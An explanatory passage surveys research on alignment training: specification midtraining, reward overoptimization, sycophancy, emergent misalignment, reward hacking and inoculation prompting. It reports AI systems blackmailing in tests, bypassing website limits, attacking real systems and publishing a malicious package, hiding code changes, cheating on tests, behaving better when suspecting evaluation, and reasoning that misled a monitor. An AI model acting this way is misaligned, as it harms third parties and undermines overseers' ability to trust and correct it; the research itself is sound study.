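Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same material rewritten as questions and answers, although the difference was smaller for open-ended questions. The trained models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A model may therefore learn to describe a character accurately without fully behaving as that character.

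To test whether the effect would last, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One received only ordinary fine-tuning. The other three were trained on constitution documents and then on either ordinary fine-tuning data, examples of harmless behaviour, or questions about the model's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning. The benefit of the documents lasted, and the models continued to improve.

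The reinforcement learning in this experiment rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about a long training run that rewards a model only for completing its tasks. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they would not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged it.

Most of Anthropic's conversations for this kind of reinforcement learning had a short system prompt or none, and no tools. The researchers also made the conversations more varied by adding longer system prompts and descriptions of tools, which helped the models improve somewhat faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. The model never needed the tools, so their presence alone seems to have made the safety training more relevant to agents.

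### Model spec midtraining

A model can often learn different things from the same fine-tuning examples. If it is trained to answer "No" to a flawed proof, it might learn to check proofs or to disagree with users. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, try to settle which it learns by training the model on documents that explain the developer's specification before fine-tuning it on examples.

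In an initial experiment on cheese preferences, training documents changed what models learned from the same fine-tuning examples. One version of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture. Both were then fine-tuned on the same statements, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in subjects such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

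The more important test used scenarios in which a company's email agent finds out that it may be replaced and could prevent this by doing harm. The fine-tuning examples were single-turn conversations with no tools. The table shows the rate of harmful actions.

| Training | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
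| Documents about the specification, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The middle row follows the first stage of deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI has used, and adding the documents improved its results a lot. The documents also reduced the number of examples needed to reach a given result by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of example. But with up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, fine-tuning alone did as well on Qwen3 as fine-tuning with the documents. Both results were then close to zero, so we can't tell from this test whether the documents still helped.

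Li and colleagues also used the method to compare ways of writing a specification. They expanded five rules into two longer versions of equal length, one that explained the reasons for the rules and one that added more detailed rules. Both worked better than the original. The explanations were more effective against what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the five rules, 12% with the detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. This gives some experimental support to Anthropic's preference for explaining values, although the test covered only one type of scenario.

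### 164 conflicting examples

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of this effect survives when the fine-tuning data is imperfect. The paper uses an invented world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. A charter sets out which crews qualify and gives priority to those that have had fewer voyages that year. It never mentions cost, whereas the competing approach is to choose the cheapest crew.

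The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. In new cases where the two led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. After the same fine-tuning, a model trained on documents about maximising profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. This confirms the basic finding from the cheese experiment in a larger model.

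The researchers next replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose the cheapest crew against the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In the reverse experiment, with the same number of examples favouring the charter, the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

It is less surprising that 2% of the examples had this effect given that the other 8,028 contained no evidence about which approach was right. A 90% chance of following the charter means odds of 9 to 1. If each conflicting example reduced those odds by 2.5%, 164 of them would reduce the odds to about 0.14 to 1, or a 12% chance. Training doesn't update a model this neatly, but the calculation shows that many small updates in one direction can overcome a strong initial preference.

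Both versions of the charter-trained model still described and endorsed the charter about equally in chat, so a developer who tested the model by asking about its principles would have missed the change. The version with conflicting examples also abandoned the charter more readily when following it meant giving up more, while the original version's behaviour hardly changed.

Real training data can easily contain a small, consistent bias. Random disagreements among raters partly cancel out, but if raters slightly prefer to hear that they are right, their errors all favour sycophancy. The stress test suggests that a developer can't rely on earlier documents about honesty to overcome such a bias.

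### Rules without demonstrations

A long specification covers more situations than a developer can demonstrate, so it matters whether a model will apply the parts it has only read about. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that used five of the charter's seven clauses, then tested the other two. GLM-4.5-Air applied those two clauses 53% of the time if it had read the charter documents and 19% if it had not. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models fully learned the five demonstrated clauses, with or without the documents.

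Even these gains depended partly on demonstrations. Many of the documents included them, such as an incident report in which a dispatcher applies a clause to particular crews. When the researchers replaced the demonstrations for the two missing clauses with general descriptions, the gains shrank.

In another experiment, fine-tuning models on some rules made them use others less often. The models were given text about "Python 4", an invented programming language with eight unusual rules, and were then fine-tuned to use four of them. GLM-4.5-Air used the other four rules in 75% of the problems that called for them before fine-tuning, and in 50% after fine-tuning on 1,024 examples, most of them Python 4 solutions. In a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters, the share fell from 48% to 9%.

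The type of later training also mattered. With supervised fine-tuning, a different Gemma model that had been trained on the charter documents followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than one that had not. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When the model could reason first, it sometimes chose the cheapest crew even after quoting the charter word for word.

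The dispatch problem in these experiments is much simpler than the situations where a developer would want good judgement, and the researchers ran most conditions only once. They also had to use published methods, which may be less effective than those AI companies use.

### Why the studies disagree

Baines and colleagues also repeated the main experiment from *Model Spec Midtraining*. When all the fine-tuning examples followed the specification, they got almost the same result, with a harmful action rate of 6% for Qwen2.5. They then replaced some of the examples with replies that broke the specification.

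| Fine-tuning examples that break the specification | Harmful actions with the documents | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |
| 20% | 67% | Higher than with the documents |

When 2% of the examples broke the specification, the documents still cut harmful actions by about half. At 20%, the model was as bad as it had been before any alignment training. Qwen3 reached that point only at 80%.

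Li and colleagues had reported that conflicting examples made less difference. Their curve for Qwen2.5 started at about 50% harmful actions, although their paper gives 5% elsewhere for the same training. The high starting point left the curve little room to rise, which may be why the method looked more robust.

The cheese result was also less consistent in other models. Baines and colleagues tried both explanations on six models and checked whether documents and fine-tuning together had a larger effect than expected from their separate effects. They found a clear extra effect in six of the twelve cases, a marginal one in another and no clear extra effect in five.

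OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported less encouraging results still in March 2026. Its researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of documents from *Alignment Pretraining*, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The documents still affected the model's answers to multiple-choice questions similar to their contents. But when tested as agents, models trained on good examples, bad examples or neither had about the same average score. In chat, models trained on good and bad examples mostly had similar results, and both did at least as well as models given no extra documents.

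Differences in later training probably explain much of the disagreement. Anthropic followed its documents with examples and rewards that favoured the same behaviour. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, and Baines and colleagues added examples that opposed the documents. The documents seem to help most when later training supports them or leaves several interpretations open, and to lose much of their influence when it rewards different behaviour.

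The documents also differed. OpenAI used short fictional scenarios in which an AI chooses well or badly, while Anthropic used a much wider range of material about a particular character and its values. OpenAI suggests that other kinds of documents, or more of them, might work better. Nobody has yet trained a model on Anthropic's documents and then given it OpenAI's later training, which would help separate the two explanations.

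### Unintended actions on real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude's actions on real websites. In some cases Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted sensitive forms it should not have. In others it worked around restrictions to get data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

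In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote to a police department about a homicide, saying "I may have information regarding this case" and describing seeing someone who matched a description, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released Claude models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like its blackmail tests. One false tip is not enough to conclude that this training was too narrow, but filling in a web form is very different from deciding whether to blackmail an engineer.

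In September, Anthropic had analysed four more serious incidents. Claude models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they attacked real systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards it puts on released models, as is normal for these exercises.

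Such cases seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. But its pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this serious. They had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted targets. Anthropic has since added one. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

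Researchers also keep finding new failures in agents after fixing old ones. Anthropic reports that in case studies following up the blackmail research, agents altered records, hid a change to code and mislabelled a transcript. A low blackmail rate is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave when the temptation is less dramatic.

### Models that recognise a test

All these measurements become less reliable if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. The ability to recognise tests is called evaluation awareness. Claude Opus 4.6 generally behaved somewhat better when it suspected a test, according to the news site Upstox. Anthropic called the effect moderate and did not think it had hidden important problems in that model.

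Tests could greatly understate how often a model behaves badly if it behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model behaves badly 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% otherwise. If it suspects a test in 80% of test conversations and 5% of real ones, researchers will measure a rate of 3.6%, while real users experience 9.6%. If further training teaches the model to recognise 95% of tests but changes nothing else, the measured rate falls by a third to 2.4%, while users still experience 9.6%.

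Training on documents about AI safety could have this effect, because many of them describe scenarios like those researchers use as tests. OpenAI raises this possibility for its own experiment and similar work. The effect might also explain why documents about badly behaved AI sometimes improved test scores.

*Teaching Claude Why* took two steps that make it less likely that the model improved by learning to recognise the test. Its experiments used models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so they could not have learned about those scenarios during pretraining. The advice dataset also contained no scenarios in which an AI faces such a temptation itself. A model might still notice that a story about an engineer's affair and a planned shutdown looks artificial.

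Believing that a situation is artificial can also make behaviour worse. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards letting it continue the task.

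The written reasoning can therefore also mislead researchers. One of Anthropic's new monitoring programs, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it judged from that reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The newer models' 30% rate is also hard to interpret, because they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

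## What else changes when one behaviour is changed?

Changing one behaviour often changes others. A model uses the same weights in every conversation, so what it learns from one kind of reply can carry over to the rest. Also, developers can reward only what they know how to score. The side effects range from unwanted mentions of goblins to potentially fatal advice.

### Pushing too hard on an imperfect score

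Over-optimisation can happen with best-of-n sampling as well as with training. At first, replies with higher scores are better. As either method pushes the score higher, it increasingly favours replies that the reward model overrates, and true quality falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against one of these, and scored the outputs with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

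If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend partly on the reward model's size and training data. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1 when d is 2 (4 nats), which takes about 147 replies. With 22,000 replies, d is 3 and the gold score falls to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

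Random error explains part of the gap between the two scores. If a score is the sum of true quality and noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, a reply that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better on average. But this kind of error only slows the improvement. Quality falls only if the reward model is systematically wrong about unusual replies. For example, it might have learned that longer replies are usually better, and training could then make replies far longer than any the raters saw.

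Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold scores. In these experiments the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds more widely, a developer still has to find the right stopping point by testing, as Janiak and colleagues did when they kept PPO's divergence below 6 nats. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method won't suit the other.

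DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's preferences and found that it follows the same curve under DPO and similar methods as under reinforcement learning. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent the decline in quality, and may have made it worse.

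### OpenAI's goblins

A reward can also teach a habit that nobody intended and no standard test measures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one that lasted for several generations of models. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

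The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that many of them appeared in replies to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which used a system prompt to make the model a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The word therefore appeared about 78 times as often per reply with Nerdy as without it.

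The prompt was only part of the cause. OpenAI used Codex to compare replies containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the replies with those words higher.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But as the words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. One would expect this if training raised the logit of "goblin" with or without the prompt. Raising a rare token's logit by 2.3 makes it about ten times as likely, so a rate of 1 in 1,000 with the prompt would become 1 in 100, and a rate of 1 in 50,000 without it would become 1 in 5,000.

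Later training could strengthen the habit, because OpenAI reuses some of its models' replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Further checks found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it used the words even more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against using the words to the developer prompt in Codex, and published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

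Filtering model-written text by keyword may not remove everything that could affect a model trained on it. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 wrote sequences of numbers. Researchers removed any sequences that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make a model misaligned. Verbal tics may not spread in the same way, but the result is a reason to test the newly trained model as well as filter its data.

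### Warmth and accuracy

A change of style can also make a model's answers wrong. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

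The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four subjects. The abstract reports an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average in the main test was 7.4 points. The increase depended on what else the user wrote.

| The user's message | Average increase in errors |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question, with admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
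| The question, with an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question, with a wrong answer that the user believes | 11.0 points |
| The question, with a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

As a control, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten to be direct and emotionally neutral. These "cold" models had error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower than the original models. Fine-tuning itself therefore did not cause the warm models' higher error rates, and their shorter replies explained very little of the increase.

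System prompts that asked for warmth had similar but weaker and less consistent effects. When users stated a wrong belief, accuracy fell by as much as 14 points in a Qwen model and 12 points in Llama 3.1 70B.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often avoid disagreement when they are being warm. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake in 30% of its warm replies and 10% of its neutral ones. If training raises the share of warm replies from 20% to 90%, the rate at which the model endorses mistakes doubles from 14% to 28%, even if every reply in the training data is accurate.

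Standard tests would probably have missed the problem. The warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and school mathematics, and they refused harmful requests about as often. The only exception was the smallest model, which did worse on general knowledge.

If the problem is that warmth and agreement usually appear together, training data could separate them. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) rewrote users' messages to be blunt and sceptical and the assistant's replies to be warm and calming, so the training examples showed warmth towards people who were hard to please. Four small models trained this way gave fewer harmful replies than they did after ordinary warmth training, and still sounded warmer than the original models. Rewriting only the users' messages kept most of the safety benefit but produced little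 or no gain in warmth.

The improvement was statistically significant in only three of eight comparisons after correcting for the number of tests. The scoring was also crude, because it looked for typical refusal phrases. When a user asks how to torture someone, in an example Cheung and Yang call a warm refusal, the model apologises, says it isn't sure what the user means, and offers to help if they explain. General knowledge scores fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points. More importantly, Cheung and Yang did not test whether the new data reduced factual errors or sycophancy, so the trade-off in the warmth study remains unsolved.

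### Where sycophancy comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is preference training. People often choose the reply that agrees with them, reward models learn this preference, and training makes such replies more common. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns that it had made the model more sycophantic, which seemed to fit this explanation. The episode suggests that a late change can make a chatbot noticeably more sycophantic, but it doesn't show where the sycophancy already in the model came from.

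In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models for sycophancy after each stage of training. They measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user pushed back, how often it agreed with the user's stated opinions, and how flattering and evasive its personal advice was. In the table, higher scores mean more sycophancy, and "preference training" means DPO or a related method.

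| Test and model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
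| Opinions, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Advice, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Advice, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it would after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from a final stage of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which one would not expect to teach flattery.

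The 92% figure slightly understates the importance of preference training. A model that ignored the user's views would score about 50% on the opinions test. Of Tülu 3's excess over 50% after preference training, 83% was already present after supervised fine-tuning, so preference training added about a sixth.

The researchers also scored the training data by how strongly it activated each model's internal direction for sycophancy. In two of the three models, the supervised fine-tuning examples scored at least as high on average as the preference training examples. There were also 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. The most sycophantic datasets often involved personas and used words such as "glad" and "fun", which fits the warmth study. In the preference pairs, the chosen replies scored higher than the rejected ones, so those pairs also pushed somewhat towards sycophancy.

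These results are good evidence against the idea that improving only the preference data can fix sycophancy. They are weaker evidence that human preferences don't cause it. Larger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote many of the supervised fine-tuning examples, so raters' preference for flattery could have reached the new models through those examples, much as the goblins reached GPT-5.5. All three models were also small and, unlike InstructGPT, none learned preferences through reinforcement learning against a reward model.

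### How narrow training can cause wider misconduct

Some side effects are much broader than the behaviour that caused them. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to coding, while the original model gave none. When a user said they were fed up with their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman, and in another answer it argued that AI should enslave humans. GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, gave misaligned answers about half the time.

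Models fine-tuned to write insecure code can also start giving bad advice on unrelated subjects, such as marriage. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not happen when the code was secure, and it did not happen to a similar degree when the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues therefore think that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself. A model that learns to sabotage unsuspecting users may be learning to act as a malicious assistant, which would explain the bad advice on other subjects.

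Developers are unlikely to train on insecure code deliberately, but reinforcement learning can accidentally teach a model to cheat. In early experiments with the MiMo-V2.6 model, its developers saw agents pass coding tasks by finding a published fix and using it to write their own. They used a separate "hack agent" to search the training environments for loopholes, closed the ones it found, and repeated the search until it could find no more (*MiMo-V2.6*, 2026). Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that cheating in just 1% of the fine-tuning examples was enough for the habit to return during later reinforcement learning and spread to other kinds of task.

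In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether models that learn to cheat on programming problems also behave worse elsewhere, as an earlier study by MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 problems whose tests were wrong, so honest solutions would fail. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. As models learned to cheat, they also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one where a model could frame a colleague for misconduct. Models that never learned to cheat did not get worse.

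### Inoculation prompting

The best way to prevent this is to close the loopholes, but developers won't always find them all. Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what else the model learns if it learns the bad behaviour. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for or permits the behaviour, then removes the instruction when people use the model.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits, but when the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the resulting model answered in English and still often used capitals.

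The size of the training updates suggests why. Suppose the first word of a Spanish answer has a probability of 0.01. A training step raises its logit in proportion to 0.99, the gap between that probability and 1. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the gap is only 0.05, so training on that word changes the weights little. The capitals are still improbable, so the model learns to use them. Preventative steering works on the same principle but uses a vector instead of words.

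Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the prompt during training on insecure code greatly reduced emergent misalignment, although the model still learned to write insecure code. Jose and Stastny told their models in the prompt that cheating was acceptable in this case. The models still cheated, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. A developer who uses this method therefore still has to fix the cheating.

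Putting the same permission into training documents did not work. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model endorsed this view, even in debate, but it learned to cheat faster than models trained without the documents and ended up more misaligned, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 over several runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. Documents that linked cheating to particular ethical views did affect what the model learned. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

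The benefit of inoculation prompting is also uncertain. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable improvement. Even when the method seems to work, the bad behaviour may return in some contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that models inoculated on insecure code behaved badly when given harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

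In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on facts about Hitler's life and learned to claim to be him when a question had a certain format. It did so 31% of the time without inoculation and almost never with it. But when the system prompt contained the inoculation instruction, the inoculated model did so nearly 100% of the time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the behaviour back in some models.

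Two simpler remedies had the same weakness. When the researchers mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But the rate was 25% when the system prompt specified answers in the form of a Python string. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code worked much better, with a rate of about 0.4% under the same prompt.

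Inoculation also worked better when the model had written its own training replies, as it does in reinforcement learning. On one set of deliberately false answers, GPT-4.1 then misbehaved only when it was given the exact inoculation prompt, and in 12% of cases instead of 22%. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a possible way to find risky prompts in advance. Prompts revived a suppressed behaviour most strongly when they produced activations similar to those during training, and this similarity predicted the behaviour better than similarity in wording did. The experiments covered only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

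A developer could instead keep what the model learns in a prompt, where people can read it. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) had one model repeatedly rewrite another's system prompt to earn more reward. One flawed reward favoured agreeing with users' delusions, but only if the users trusted AI. Models trained with reinforcement learning learned to treat the two kinds of user differently and rarely mentioned why in their reasoning. The optimised prompts often included the strategy in plain words. Deleting those lines reduced the cheating and improved the replies by the standard the researchers actually cared about.

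The comparison somewhat favours prompts, because the researchers chose tricks that a model can perform without reasoning about them and, in most runs, told the rewriting model to look for exploits. Reinforcement learning can still earn more reward, though it needed 20 to 160 times as many attempts. Even a developer who plans to use reinforcement learning could optimise a prompt first, to find out with far fewer attempts what behaviour a reward encourages.

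### Less variety

Post-training can also make a model's replies more alike, which fits the results of Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments and Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests. Best-of-n and GRPO are less useful when replies are alike, because both methods depend on differences between them.

The formula for the ideal trained model shows how small differences in reward can have this effect. Suppose a model is initially equally likely to begin a story in three ways, all equally good, but the reward model gives the most familiar opening 1.0 and the others 0.9. With a β of 0.5, the familiar opening's share rises only from 33% to 38%. With a β of 0.05 it rises to 79%, and with a β of 0.02 to 99%. The gap of 0.1 might be only noise in the ratings, but a low β makes the model strongly favour the familiar opening.

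A higher β keeps more variety but weakens the reward's effect on behaviour that needs to change. Raising the temperature is easier, but it makes poor tokens more likely along with good ones.

If the developer still has the reference model, it can blend the two models' log-probabilities during decoding, giving the trained model a weight of λ:

(1 − λ) × ln P_ref + λ × ln P* = ln P_ref + (λ/β) × reward + a constant

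This is the solution for a model trained with β/λ in place of β. Setting λ to 0.5 has the same effect as raising β from 0.05 to 0.1, and it reduces the familiar opening's share from 79% to 58% without new training. The result is exact for a single choice and approximate for a long reply written token by token. The method requires running both models.

Someone who can't see the logits can ask for several different openings in one reply. The model then writes each opening with the earlier ones in its context, so it is less likely to repeat itself than in separate conversations.
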